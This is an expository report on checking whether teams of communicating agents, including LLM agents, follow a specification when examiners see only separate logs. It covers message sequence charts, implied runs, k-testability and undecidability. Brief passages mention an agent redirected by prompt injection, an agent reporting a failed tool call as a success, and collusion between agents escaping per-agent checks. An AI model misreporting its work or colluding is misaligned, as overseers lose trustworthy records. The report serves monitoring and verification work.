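# Verifying the joint behaviour of multi-agent systems from partial observations

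## Specifying message exchange between agents, and what an observer records

A multi-agent system is a set of participants that act separately and coordinate by exchanging messages. Verifying its joint behaviour means establishing that the participants, taken together, do only what a specification allows. Often nobody can observe the whole system. Each participant keeps its own record, there is no common clock to put the records in order, and an examiner may be able to read only one or a few of them at a time. Computer scientists developed much of the theory in the early 2000s for telecommunications protocols and distributed software. The problem now arises again with teams of agents built on large language models (LLMs), which plan, call software tools and hand work to one another.

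Such teams already have common message formats. *PCM* (2026) observes that Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardise the framing, addressing and transport of messages. They do not specify which agents must hear from which others before acting. A team needs a separate specification for that, and someone has to check that the team follows it.

### A team of four agents

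*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) uses a small example to introduce ZipperGen, a tool that generates each agent's program from a description of the whole workflow. A Planner receives a task, writes a plan and decides whether the plan needs review. If it does, the Planner sends it to a Reviewer (here a human), who sends a critique to an Orchestrator. If it does not, the Planner notes that it skipped the review. Either way, the Planner also sends the plan to an Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator then writes a summary from the critique and the result. Its critique field starts as "no review" and keeps that value if nobody reviews the plan.

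Can an examiner who reads the four records separately tell whether the team followed this procedure? Bollig and colleagues warn about a failure in which the Planner asks for a review but, without waiting for it, also sends the plan to the Executor. The Executor's result reaches the Orchestrator before the Reviewer has picked up the plan. An Orchestrator that processes messages in order of arrival will then take the result before the critique.

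Their example can be extended to a case where the Orchestrator finalises immediately, with the critique field still at "no review". The Planner's and Reviewer's records are exactly right for a reviewed plan, the Executor's record looks the same with or without a review, and the Orchestrator's record is exactly right for a plan that needed no review. All four records pass, even though the team has ignored a human reviewer's critique. An examiner who compared the Planner's and Orchestrator's records would have caught this, because they belong to different branches of the procedure.

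In this story, however, the critique is still in a message queue that the Orchestrator never went back to. Whether the story counts as a real failure of separate checking depends on whether the examiner may assume that agents receive every message sent to them, which the formal model specifies.

### Runs as message sequence charts

A process is any participant with its own sequence of events, whether an agent, a tool, or a shared store such as a database. Each ordered pair of processes has a channel. Channels are reliable and first-in-first-out (FIFO), so $q$ receives messages from $p$ in the order $p$ sent them. The sender does not wait for the receiver. The events are sends, written $p!q(m)$ when $p$ sends message $m$ to $q$, and receives, written $q?p(m)$ when $q$ receives $m$ from $p$. Bollig and colleagues add internal events for LLM calls, tool calls and human decisions, and treat them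 as opaque.

A run is one complete joint execution of all the processes. Its usual formal picture is the message sequence chart (MSC), a notation with an International Telecommunication Union standard behind it. Bhateja, Gastin and colleagues (2007), in *Local testing of message sequence charts is difficult*, define an MSC as a finite set of labelled events with a partial order $\le$ that meets four conditions:

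1. The events of each process stand in a single sequence, the local order.
2. On every channel, the number of sends of each message type equals the number of receives, so nothing is left in transit at the end.
3. Every channel is FIFO across all message types.
4. The order $\le$ consists of the local orders, the rule that a send comes before its own receive, and whatever follows from chaining these together. It contains nothing else.

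The fourth condition defines the causal order. One event precedes another exactly when a path of any number of steps leads from the first to the second, where each step follows the sequence of a process or a message from sender to receiver. The causal past of an event $e$ consists of all events with a path to $e$. Two events with no path in either direction are concurrent, regardless of their wall-clock times. Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis (2002), in *Realizability and Verification of MSC Graphs*, use an equivalent definition with an explicit one-to-one matching of sends to receives. They note that networks without FIFO delivery can use a weaker condition, which only forbids identical messages between the same two processes from overtaking each other.

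Condition 2 rules out the ignored critique, because a joint execution in which the Orchestrator never receives it is not an MSC. If the examiner can assume that the run is an MSC, the four separate records suffice for this workflow. A Planner that asked for a review sent the plan to the Reviewer. The Reviewer therefore received it and sent a critique, and the Orchestrator received that critique, so the Orchestrator's record cannot be that of a skipped review. For other specifications, the separate records do not suffice even under this assumption, because the specification can forbid a run in which every message arrives and every separate record is correct. Such a run is an implied run, which the literature calls an "implied scenario".

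The fourth condition matters to anyone who writes such workflows. In the reviewed branch, no path connects the Reviewer's work with the Executor's, so the two are concurrent and the chart does not order them. A team that wants the review to finish before execution starts needs to add a message, such as an approval from the Reviewer to the Executor, because declaring the order is not enough.

A run from Bhateja and colleagues with only three messages shows the causal order at work. Picture three vertical lines for processes $p$, $q$ and $r$, with time running downwards. An arrow $m_1$ goes from $p$ to $q$. Below it an arrow $m_2$ goes from $q$ to $r$. A third arrow, $m_3$, leaves $p$ after $m_1$ and reaches $r$ after $m_2$. That makes six events. A linear ordering of the run (a "linearization") is a list of all six that respects the causal order. Two of them are:

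- $p!q(m_1),\ q?p(m_1),\ q!r(m_2),\ p!r(m_3),\ r?q(m_2),\ r?p(m_3)$
- $p!q(m_1),\ p!r(m_3),\ q?p(m_1),\ q!r(m_2),\ r?q(m_2),\ r?p(m_3)$

Only $p$'s sending of $m_3$ can change position in the order. It must come after $p$ sends $m_1$ and before $r$ receives $m_3$, while the other five events form a chain. This gives four linear orderings, all of which describe the same run. In the ordering that starts with both of $p$'s sends, $m_3$ is sent before $m_2$ but $r$ receives it after $m_2$. FIFO allows this because it applies to each channel separately.

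Gastin (2008) points out in *Local testing of MSCs* that one linear ordering of its events is enough to rebuild a message sequence chart. Sorting the events by process recovers each process's sequence, and joining the nth send on each channel to the nth receive on it recovers the messages.

### Specifications as graphs

A specification is a set of allowed runs. The review workflow has two, one for each branch, so a designer can draw both. A protocol with repetition has infinitely many runs and needs a finite description. The usual description is a message sequence graph (MSG), a finite directed graph with some initial nodes, some final nodes, and an MSC at every node. Concatenating the MSCs along a path from an initial node to a final node gives one allowed run.

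Concatenation works process by process. If $M_1$ has events $E^1$ and order $\le_1$, and $M_2$ has events $E^2$ and order $\le_2$, then $M_1 \circ M_2$ has all the events of both and the order

$$\le \;=\; \Big(\le_1 \,\cup\, \le_2 \,\cup\, \bigcup_{p} E^1_p \times E^2_p\Big)^{*}$$

where $E^1_p$ is the set of $p$'s events in $M_1$ and the star means "close under chaining". In words, each process finishes its own part of $M_1$ before it starts its own part of $M_2$, and no process waits for any other. All processes follow the same path through the graph, as Gastin puts it, but some may be unboundedly far ahead of the rest.

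That freedom is where the trouble starts. Much of the theory is about regular specifications. A specification is regular when a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can read the events of any linear ordering one by one and decide whether they form an allowed run. Regularity has a close connection with how full the channels get. A specification has channel bound $B$ if no channel ever holds more than $B$ messages: for every allowed run, every initial stretch $v$ of every linear ordering of that run, and every channel from $p$ to $q$,

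$$\#_{p!q}(v) - \#_{q?p}(v) \le B,$$

where $\#$ counts events of the given kind. Every regular specification has some such bound.

Even a very small graph can have a set of linear orderings that no finite automaton recognises. Alur and colleagues give the example of a single node with an edge back to itself, where the node's MSC is one message from one process to another. The sender can go round the loop any number of times before the receiver does anything, so the channel has no bound. The linear orderings look like correctly nested parentheses, with a send for each opening bracket and a receive for each closing one, which is a textbook example of a language that finite automata cannot recognise.

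But bounding the channels does not guarantee regularity. Bhateja and colleagues draw a graph with two nodes in a loop and four processes $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$. Each turn round the loop carries traffic between $p$ and $q$ and between $r$ and $s$, but none between the pairs. In every allowed run, $p$ sends to $q$ as many times as $r$ sends to $s$. But either pair can get ahead of the other, so an automaton reading the events would have to store the difference between the two counts, which can be arbitrarily large. This is true even if every message gets an answer before the next one goes out, so that no channel ever holds more than one message.

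Both graphs violate a condition called local synchronization (Alur and colleagues call a graph that meets it "bounded"). For each loop in the graph, an arrow runs from one process to another if the first sends the second a message somewhere in the loop. The graph is locally synchronized if, for every loop, all the processes active in it can reach one another along these arrows. The self-loop fails because no arrow leads from the receiver back to the sender, and the four-process graph fails because no arrows connect the two pairs.

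The review workflow passes trivially because it contains no loops. It fails if the team takes on one task after another, because the Planner never receives a message and could issue its hundredth plan while the Executor is still working on the first. Adding a message from the Orchestrator to the Planner at the end of each round fixes this. Every active agent can then reach every other, and no channel holds more than one message at a time.

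Local synchronization is sufficient but not necessary for an MSG to be regular. An algorithm can check it, whereas regularity itself is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for every MSG. According to Alur and colleagues, the time needed to check local synchronization grows exponentially with the number of processes but only linearly with the size of the graph.

### What the observer records

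The local log of a process is the ordered list of events it takes part in during a run. For the three-message run, $p$'s log is "send $m_1$ to $q$, send $m_3$ to $r$", $q$'s is "receive $m_1$ from $p$, send $m_2$ to $r$", and $r$'s is "receive $m_2$ from $q$, receive $m_3$ from $p$". A group observation is the set of local logs of all the processes in a chosen group, taken from the same run.

An examiner with only the logs of the group of $p$ and $r$ can match the sending of $m_3$ to its receipt. The examiner can also see $m_1$ leave for $q$ and $m_2$ arrive from $q$, but has nothing to connect them. In the full run, $p$'s sending of $m_1$ causally precedes $r$'s receipt of $m_2$, through $q$. The group observation loses that ordering because Bhateja and colleagues build its order only from local orders and messages between members. With all three logs, the examiner can rebuild the whole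 chart by FIFO matching. Partial observation therefore makes a difference only when the group is smaller than the whole system, or when the examiner cannot tell which logs come from the same run.

All this assumes that the logs are complete and true, and neither assumption is safe with LLM agents. *PCM* describes an agent that tells another "the refund tests passed". A prompt injection (text planted in its input) may have redirected the agent, or the agent may have reported a failed tool call as a success. Authenticating the channel proves who sent the message, but not that the report is true. The protocol that *PCM* proposes attaches cryptographic evidence that someone other than the agent recorded the event. In the terms used here, the tool process's log corroborates the agent's log, which requires treating the tool as a process and keeping its log.

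Incomplete recordings cause trouble in practice too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) runs formal monitors over attack recordings that security researchers had already published, including 36,700 runs from the AgentDojo benchmark and 483 attack chains from the STAC benchmark. Its central finding is that the usefulness of such monitoring depends as much on what the recording contains as on how expressive the specification language is. An examiner cannot check a rule about an event that was not recorded, however precise the rule is.

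### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Can we check this system locally?" may mean any of three things.

The verification question may concern only the specification. Suppose an examiner observes every group of $k$ processes, one group at a time, and compares each observation with the allowed runs. The specification is $k$-testable if no forbidden run would pass every comparison. This question can be posed without running the system, and its input is a graph and the number $k$.

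One may also want to know whether a single recorded run belongs to the specification. Alur and colleagues show that deciding whether a given MSC is among the allowed runs of an MSG is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, though the problem becomes polynomial once the number of processes has a fixed limit. Deciding only whether each local log, taken separately, occurs in some allowed run takes quadratic time. This check is faster because each log can follow its own path through the graph, whereas the full check must find a single path that fits all the logs at once. A run can therefore pass the faster check without conforming to the specification.

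Lastly, the object of interest may be a running system, which can produce many runs, most of which nobody will record. For this case, Bhateja and colleagues describe local testing, in which a tester replaces one or more components with test processes and records how these interact with the rest of the system. A passed test covers only the runs that occurred. With LLM agents, which can respond differently to the same input, those may be a small share of the possible runs.

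If the specification is $k$-testable, every forbidden run that occurs will show up in the observation of some group of $k$ agents, though the tester still needs adequate coverage. If it is not $k$-testable, even exhaustive tests on groups of $k$ cannot rule out a forbidden run.

Two terms have different meanings in neighbouring fields, which can mislead a reader searching the literature. In automata theory, *Verification Tools for Checking some kinds of Testability* (Trahtman, 2003) defines a "locally testable" language as one where a word's membership depends only on its beginning, its end and the set of short substrings inside it. This definition does not involve distributed observers. In logics of strategic ability, such as the one studied in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026), partial observation limits the agents, who must choose their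 actions on incomplete information, whereas here it limits the examiner.

### How verification work on LLM agents treats concurrency

Little of this theory has reached the people who verify LLM agents. The best evidence is *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026, since revised), a systematic survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of such agents. Only two of the verification studies deal with multi-agent systems, and both, in the survey's words, "collapse the system into a single-threaded formalism". One checks task allocation among several manufacturing robots against a single composed automaton. The other, AgentVerify, places the LLM inside one finite-state machine as a component that may return any output. The survey's table of verification costs also lists the runtime monitors AgentSpec and ProbGuard as not evaluated for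 more than one agent, and the static checker AgentProof as limited to single-agent workflows.

A single automaton can be a valid model, since the linear orderings of an MSC specification are also sequences of events, and the definition of regularity relies on that. But it leaves out who can see the sequence. A model checker working on a composed automaton has access to the global state at every step, which an examiner with separate logs never has. This simplification may be close to accurate for some teams. Dantas and colleagues describe two multi-agent platforms, for disaster response and wildfire monitoring, that rely on a controlled, deterministic order of execution. The simplification is less apt for the review workflow, where a human and an Executor work at the same time.

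Dantas and colleagues themselves consider per-agent verification insufficient, because it cannot capture collusion, cascading failures or misplaced trust between agents. They also point out that, for the standard branching-time logics, the complexity of verification in the size of the model rises from polynomial for one agent to PSPACE-complete for several composed agents.

The figure of two studies is best treated as a minimum. One reviewer did the original screening, and when three of the survey's authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant records that it had missed. The survey also cites work outside its 38 studies that comes closer to the problem. For example, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) classifies recorded traces of several agents after the fact against a formal consistency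 contract.

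## How correct local observations can add up to a forbidden run

*Inference of Message Sequence Charts* (Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, first published in 2000) introduces implied runs with an imaginary nuclear power plant. Two stores, UR and NA, hold the amounts of uranium and nitric acid in the plant's daily supply. The amounts must be equal to avoid an accident. Two clients update the stores by sending a message to UR and then to NA. Client 1 sends "inc", a request to add one unit, and Client 2 sends "double", a request to double the amount. Each store performs an operation when it receives the message.

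The specification allows two runs. In the inc-first run, both stores receive "inc" before "double", and in the double-first run they receive them in the opposite order. If both amounts start at 10, the inc-first run takes each of them to 11 and then 22, while the double-first run takes each of them to 20 and then 21. Either result is safe because both stores end with the same amount.

Now suppose Client 1 updates UR, Client 2 updates both stores, and Client 1 then updates NA. UR receives "inc" before "double" and holds 22, while NA receives them in the opposite order and holds 21.

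| | Inc-first run | Double-first run | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1's log | inc to UR, inc to NA | inc to UR, inc to NA | inc to UR, inc to NA |
| Client 2's log | double to UR, double to NA | double to UR, double to NA | double to UR, double to NA |
| UR's log | inc, double | double, inc | inc, double |
| NA's log | inc, double | double, inc | double, inc |
| Final amounts (UR, NA) | 22, 22 | 21, 21 | 22, 21 |

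Every log in the mixed run also occurs in an allowed run. The clients' logs are the same in all three runs, UR's log matches its log in the inc-first run, and NA's matches its log in the double-first run. An examiner who reads the logs one at a time therefore has to pass all four. The same is true of the mirror image of this run, in which UR doubles first and ends at 21 while NA ends at 22.

*Implied message sequence charts*, a patent by Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis on the same method, points out that neither allowed run causes the trouble on its own. If only the inc-first run were allowed, each store could take Client 1's message first, regardless of arrival order. When the specification allows both orders, each store can choose either, and no message makes their choices agree. Database designers know the problem as serializability, the requirement that overlapping transactions have the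 same effect as if they had run one after another.

Of the six possible pairs of logs, only the pair from UR and NA reveals the accident. Every other pair includes at least one client's log, which fits both allowed runs, so the pair matches whichever allowed run fits the other log. An examiner who can read only the clients' logs therefore cannot detect the accident.

Alur and colleagues note that scenario specifications are usually partial, so an implied run missing from the specification may be a bug or an omission, and the designer has to decide which. If Client 2 added two units instead of doubling, the mixed run would leave 13 in both stores, and the designer could add that run to the specification.

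### Implied runs and k-testability

The general definitions come from Bhateja and colleagues. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all $n$ processes and $L$ the set of allowed runs. For a run $M$ and a group $P \subseteq \mathcal{P}$, write $M{\upharpoonright}P$ for the group observation. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a family of groups, namely those that the examiner is able to observe. Then $M$ is $\mathcal{T}$-implied by $L$ if

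$$\text{for every } P \in \mathcal{T} \text{ there is a run } M_P \in L \text{ such that } M_P{\upharpoonright}P = M{\upharpoonright}P.$$

A forbidden run $M$ can match an allowed run on every group only because the allowed run $M_P$ may differ from group to group. In the power plant, the only allowed run that matches UR's log is the inc-first run, and the only one that matches NA's log is the double-first run. If a single allowed run matched $M$ on every group, and the groups covered all the processes, that run would have the same logs as $M$ and would therefore be $M$.

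Let $\mathcal{T}_k$ be the family of all groups of exactly $k$ processes. A run is $k$-implied if it is $\mathcal{T}_k$-implied, and a specification is $k$-testable if it allows every run that it $k$-implies. The power-plant specification is not 1-testable, but it is 2-testable, because a run that passes every check on pairs must have the same order at both stores, and the clients' logs rule out any other difference from an allowed run.

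Every allowed run is $k$-implied under this definition, since it matches itself. Gastin uses "implied" only for runs outside the specification. The same specifications are $k$-testable under both usages.

The $k$-closure of $L$, written $\mathrm{cl}_k(L)$, is the set of all runs that $L$ $k$-implies. A specification is $k$-testable exactly when it equals its $k$-closure. For the power plant, $\mathrm{cl}_1(L)$ consists of the two allowed runs and the two mixed ones. Taking the closure again adds nothing, because the runs added the first time contain no new group observations. So if a designer has a finite list of charts and finds all the implied runs harmless, adding those runs once gives a $k$-testable specification.

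The Planner's review workflow is 1-testable, because only complete runs count.

### Four processes and an ambiguous message

In the power plant the clients behave identically in both allowed runs. Bhateja and colleagues have an example in which every process behaves differently in the two allowed runs, and separate observation still fails. There are four processes $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ and only one type of message, $m$. The specification allows two runs:

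- $M_1$: $p$ sends $m$ to $q$ and then to $s$.
- $M_2$: $r$ sends $m$ to $s$, and $s$ then receives another $m$ from $p$.

In the forbidden run $M'$, $p$ sends to $q$ and then to $s$, while $r$ also sends to $s$, and $s$ receives $r$'s message before $p$'s. In Gastin's account, $p$ and $q$ each observe what they would in $M_1$, and $r$ and $s$ each observe what they would in $M_2$. All four logs are therefore correct, and $M'$ is 1-implied.

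It is not 2-implied, because no allowed run produces both the log of $p$ and the log of $s$. The log of $p$ has messages to both $q$ and $s$, which happens only in $M_1$, while the log of $s$ has messages from both $r$ and $p$, which happens only in $M_2$. The same conflict occurs in every pair with one member from $\{p,q\}$ and one from $\{r,s\}$, four of the six pairs in total.

The problem arises because the message from $p$ to $s$ is the same in both allowed runs, so $s$ cannot tell from it whether $p$ has also written to $q$. In effect, the specification requires exactly one of two opening messages, either $p$'s to $q$ or $r$'s to $s$, but $p$ and $r$ have no way to agree on which. $M'$ contains both. A run that contains neither, only the message from $p$ to $s$, is also 1-implied, because $p$ and $q$ then have their logs from $M_2$, and $r$ and $s$ have theirs from $M_1$.

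Gastin states that this specification is 2-testable. This holds because each process has different logs in $M_1$ and $M_2$ (for $q$ and $r$, one of the two is empty), so a single log is enough to identify the allowed run it came from. If every pair of logs matches some allowed run, all four logs must match the same one, so the run is $M_1$ or $M_2$.

### Larger groups never do worse

Observing pairs of processes instead of single processes fixed the problem in both examples. It is easy to prove that observing larger groups can only help.

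Suppose that $L$ is $k$-testable with $k < n$, and let $M$ be any run that $L$ $(k+1)$-implies. Let $P$ be any group of $k$ processes. Since $k < n$, we can add another process to $P$ to form a group $P'$ of $k+1$. Some allowed run has the same $P'$-observation as $M$, and therefore the same $P$-observation. This holds for every $P$, so $M$ is $k$-implied. Because $L$ is $k$-testable, $M$ is an allowed run. So $L$ is $(k+1)$-testable.

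With $n$ processes, every specification is $n$-testable. The only group of size $n$ is the whole system, so an $n$-implied run $M$ has exactly the same logs as some allowed run. A full set of logs fixes the chart, so the two runs are the same and $M$ is allowed. In terms of closures,

$$L = \mathrm{cl}_n(L) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_{n-1}(L) \subseteq \dots \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_2(L) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_1(L).$$

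Every specification therefore has a smallest $k$ between 1 and $n$ at which it becomes testable, but no algorithm can find this $k$ for every graph.

An examiner may not need to check every group of that size. For the power plant, one joint reading of the two stores is enough if the examiner also checks each client's log separately. Bhateja and colleagues describe finding a minimal set of tests as an interesting problem for future work.

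### A rule that no pair can check

An example invented for this report shows that pairs do not always suffice. Three senders $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ each have a private partner, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$. In every run, each sender sends its partner one message, either 0 or 1, and there is no other communication. A run is allowed if the number of 1s is even, so the four allowed runs, written as the three bits sent, are 000, 011, 101 and 110.

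In the forbidden run 111, the logs of $A_1$ and $A_2$ show that both sent a 1, as in the allowed run 110. The logs of $A_1$ and $A_3$ match 101, and those of $A_2$ and $A_3$ match 011. Replacing a sender by its partner changes nothing, since the partner's log contains the same bit. A sender and its own partner together show only one bit, and either value of that bit occurs in some allowed run. Every observation of two processes in 111 therefore matches an allowed run, so 111 is 2-implied. The same is true of 100, 010 and 001, because for any two bits, some value of the third makes the total even. So the 2-closure consists of all eight possible runs.

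The three senders together expose 111, as does any group with one member from each sender-partner pair. Eight of the 20 groups of three are of this kind, and the other twelve observe at most two of the bits. The specification is 3-testable because any run that passes the checks on all groups of three also passes the check on the three senders, which requires an even number of 1s.

This specification is simple, with finitely many runs, no loops, and at most one message in a channel at any time. Its rule restricts the three senders jointly without restricting any two of them.

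The example extends to $m$ senders with $m$ private partners and the same rule. Any group of $m-1$ processes leaves out at least one sender-partner pair entirely. If a run has an odd number of 1s, flipping the bit of an omitted pair produces an allowed run and leaves the group's logs unchanged. Every forbidden run is therefore $(m-1)$-implied, whereas the $m$ senders together can tell allowed runs from forbidden ones. An examiner needs groups of $m$ processes, which is half the system, and has to pick groups that contain a member of every pair. With ten pairs, only 1,024 of the 184,756 groups of ten do.

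A shared budget works in much the same way. Suppose that each of a hundred agents can make one purchase from its own supplier, but the team may make at most ten. If eleven agents buy something, observations of any ten agents include at most ten purchases, which is consistent with an allowed run in which no other agent bought anything. Proving that the team exceeded its budget requires observing all eleven buyers.

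According to Gastin, for every number $n$ of processes and every $k$ below $n$ there is a regular specification that is not $k$-testable, so an examiner may need the logs of every process. For example, suppose a specification for two processes allows either $p$ to send a question and $q$ to answer it, or $q$ to ask and $p$ to answer, with the same message type throughout. If both ask at the same time, their messages cross. Each log then records a send followed by a receive, just as it would if that process had asked first and received an answer. The examiner needs both logs to see that both processes asked first, which the specification forbids.

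The same problem arises in database theory. The four allowed bit patterns of the three senders form a table with four rows and three columns. We can split it into three smaller tables, one for each pair of columns, and then join these by keeping every row whose pairs of values all appear in the smaller tables. The joined table has eight rows, and the extra four are the forbidden patterns. A table that gains no rows when split and rejoined this way satisfies a join dependency. Alur and colleagues translate any table split this way into a set of charts, with one process for each group of columns and one chart for each row. Each process handles only the values in its own columns, so joining the logs adds a run exactly when joining the smaller tables adds a row. They use this to prove that checking even a finite set of charts for 1-implied runs is computationally hard.

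### What a failure of k-testability means

Suppose a specification is not $k$-testable, and let $M$ be a forbidden run that it $k$-implies. Compare a system that produces exactly the allowed runs with one that also produces $M$. Each group of $k$ can make the same set of observations in both systems, so no amount of testing with such groups can tell the systems apart.

Counting how often each observation occurs may not help either. In the example of the three senders, suppose one team picks one of the four allowed runs at random, each with probability one quarter. In a second team, the senders toss independent fair coins, so half of its runs break the rule. The logs of any two processes contain the same combinations with the same frequencies in both teams, so an examiner who sees only pairs cannot tell the teams apart, however many runs they observe.

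These conclusions assume that the examiner checks each group's observation against the specification separately, without combining the logs from a run. In *Global and Local Testing from Message Sequence Charts*, Longuet distinguishes the setting where observations stay local from the one where the tester gathers them after each test.

An observation that matches no allowed run proves that the system has broken the specification, whether or not the specification is $k$-testable. For example, if an agent sends a message that no allowed run contains, that agent's log alone is enough to prove the violation. But if the specification is not $k$-testable, observations that each match an allowed run cannot prove that the system conforms.

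### Why separate programs produce the implied runs

An examiner might overlook an implied run, and a system assembled from separate programs will be able to carry it out. The subject began with this second problem, when Alur and colleagues asked which sets of charts a distributed system can implement.

Building such a system from a specification means giving each process a program that can produce exactly the logs that the process has in the allowed runs. This program is the projection of the specification onto that process. *Realisability and Complementability of Multiparty Session Types* (2025), which studies protocol descriptions used in programming languages, obtains the projection from a global automaton whose transitions are messages. Projecting onto $p$ replaces each message with $p$'s part in it: a send if $p$ is the sender, a receive if $p$ is the receiver, and a silent step otherwise.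 The projected programs then run together and exchange messages.

In the power plant, UR's and NA's programs each accept the two updates in either order. Each client's program sends its two messages and stops. Each of the four programs is faithful to the specification, but together they can produce the mixed run.

Rewriting the programs cannot rule out 1-implied runs, because any implementation that can perform every allowed run can also perform every 1-implied run. Let $M$ be a 1-implied run. For each process, there is an allowed run in which it has the same log as in $M$. The implementation can perform that allowed run, so the process's program can produce the whole log. Suppose all the programs start and take their steps in the order of some linearization of $M$. What a program can do next depends only on its own state and the messages waiting for it. Each program is following a log it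 can produce, so its state allows the next step. The messages it must receive are available in time because $M$ is a proper chart, in which every receive comes after its send, and the channels are first-in-first-out. Every program therefore completes its log, and together they perform $M$.

Conversely, the projected programs produce only 1-implied runs, since each program produces only logs from allowed runs. Their joint behaviour is therefore exactly $\mathrm{cl}_1(L)$. Alur and colleagues prove that any implementation of this kind that produces all the allowed runs must also produce every other run in $\mathrm{cl}_1(L)$. They call a specification weakly realizable if some implementation produces all its allowed runs and no others. This is possible exactly when $\mathrm{cl}_1(L) = L$, which is the definition of 1-testability. Bhateja and Mukund also equate weak realizability with 1-testability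 in *Tagging make local testing of message-passing systems feasible*. One reason for this equivalence is that a program that acts on its own log has the same information as an examiner who reads only that log.

The patent by Alur and colleagues describes a procedure that designers can use, before anyone writes the programs, to check whether a list of required runs makes any run on a forbidden list unavoidable. For each forbidden run, the procedure checks whether every process's log also appears among the required runs. If this is true of any forbidden run, no implementation can meet both lists. If it is true of none, the programs projected from the required runs perform all of those runs and none of the forbidden ones.

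The argument also applies to existing systems. Alur and colleagues suggest collecting the charts by running a program repeatedly, even when it is available only as a black box. Someone who had recorded one inc-first run and one double-first run at the power plant could conclude that the mixed run is possible without having seen it. This inference can be wrong if the model is incomplete. For example, if the clients coordinate through a lock file that the charts leave out, the mixed run may be impossible.

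An implementation can avoid the implied runs without contradicting the theorem. It can give up some of the allowed runs, as when both stores always take Client 1's message first, or its messages can carry more information than the specification lists. Alur and colleagues report that every finite set of charts is realizable in a framework by Mukund, Narayan Kumar and Sohoni, where programs may choose their own message contents and a global condition on the final states of all the processes determines which executions count. Alur and colleagues prefer to have each program determine locally whether it has finished, which they consider more suitable for distributed systems.

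The word "weakly" is there because an implementation may still get stuck. In another example from Alur and colleagues, two processes try to agree on a value by sending each other their preferences. The specification allows two runs, one where both send $a$ and one where both send $b$. It is 1-testable, since a process that sent $a$ and received $b$ has a log that no allowed run contains. But one program may choose $a$ while the other chooses $b$, and each then waits for a message that never comes. No forbidden run has taken place, because the execution never becomes a complete run. An examiner who knows that the system has stopped, and is not merely slow, can still detect the failure from a single log, because it breaks off after one event.

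## Why no algorithm can settle the question in general

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every message sequence graph and number $k$, whether the graph's specification is $k$-testable. This holds even for regular specifications, in which no channel ever holds more than a fixed number of messages, because such a specification can imply runs in which the number of messages in a channel grows without limit.

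### Bounded specifications with unbounded implied runs

Bhateja and colleagues demonstrate this with two processes and a loop made of two blocks. In a version of their example, $p$ begins every block by sending $q$ a message, and $q$ sends one reply in a single block and two in a double block. All messages have the same content, and any sequence of single and double blocks is an allowed run. Since $p$ starts a new block only after receiving every reply from the last one, the channel from $p$ to $q$ never holds more than one message, and the channel back never holds more than two. Both blocks have messages in both directions, so the graph is locally synchronized and the specification is regular.

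Now take $p$'s log from the allowed run with four singles followed by two doubles, and $q$'s log from the allowed run with two doubles followed by four singles. The two logs fit together into one run:

1. $p$ sends its first message and $q$ replies twice. In $p$'s log the first reply completes a single block, so $p$ sends a second message. The second reply completes another single block, so $p$ sends a third.
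2. $q$ receives the second message and again replies twice. This completes two more single blocks for $p$, which sends its fourth and fifth messages.
3. At this point $p$ has sent five messages and $q$ has received two, so three are in transit.
4. From here on $p$ needs two replies for each message and $q$ sends only one, so the backlog shrinks. Both logs are complete once $p$ has sent six messages and $q$ has sent eight, and the channels are then empty.

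The run is 1-implied because each log occurs in an allowed run. It is also forbidden, because $p$'s log and $q$'s log each fit only one path through the graph, and the two paths differ.

Nothing limits the backlog to three. Let $p$'s log have $2k$ singles and then $k$ doubles, and let $q$'s log have $k$ doubles and then $2k$ singles. After receiving $k$ messages, $q$ has sent $2k$ replies, which is enough for $p$ to finish all its singles and send one message more. The number of messages in transit from $p$ to $q$ is then

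$$(2k+1) - k = k+1.$$

*Causal closure for MSC languages* (Adsul, Mukund and colleagues, 2005) gives a version with four processes. Processes $p$ and $q$ follow one sequence of blocks, $r$ and $s$ follow another, and $k$ messages accumulate between $p$ and $s$. Bhateja and Mukund identify the same root cause for observers of larger groups.

The closure of the two-process specification has no channel bound, so no finite automaton can recognise it. This rules out the obvious method of building an automaton for the closure and comparing it with the specification's. The method does work if sender and receiver always act at the same moment, because no message is ever in transit and the projected programs have only finitely many joint states. Bhateja and colleagues call the undecidability "somewhat surprising" because the corresponding problem for such synchronous systems is decidable.

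Alur and colleagues point out that an overfull channel only shows that a partial run has left the specification. This happens, for example, when the specification allows at most two messages in a channel and the separate programs can put three there. An implied run has to be complete, so someone still has to find out whether the partial run can be completed, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

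### Post's correspondence problem

The proofs rely on a puzzle named after the logician Emil Post. Imagine tiles with a word $v_i$ on the top half and a word $w_i$ on the bottom half, with an unlimited supply of each type. Can a player lay some tiles in a row so that the top reads the same as the bottom? In symbols, given pairs $(v_1,w_1),\dots,(v_r,w_r)$, is there a sequence of indices $i_1,\dots,i_m$ such that

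$$v_{i_1}v_{i_2}\cdots v_{i_m} = w_{i_1}w_{i_2}\cdots w_{i_m}\,?$$

In the modified version of the problem, the row has to start with tile 1.

Suppose tile 1 is $(aab, a)$ and tile 2 is $(b, abb)$, with the top string written first in each pair. The sequence 1, 2 is a solution because the top, $aab\cdot b$, and the bottom, $a\cdot abb$, both equal $aabb$.

Trying longer and longer rows will find a solution if there is one, but may never end if there is none. Suppose, for instance, that the second pair is replaced by $(ab, ab)$. After tile 1 the top is ahead by the letters $ab$, and each copy of tile 2 matches these letters on the bottom and adds $ab$ to the top again. A second copy of tile 1 leaves a surplus that starts with $b$, and no bottom word starts with $b$, so no tile can follow. A person can see that these tiles have no solution, but no algorithm can recognise every set of tiles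 that has none.

The standard proof translates an arbitrary computer program into a set of tiles. The top row spells out the program's computation, one step ahead of the bottom row. The tiles that let the bottom row catch up also add the next step to the top row, so the rows can only become equal if the program halts. An algorithm for the puzzle would therefore decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

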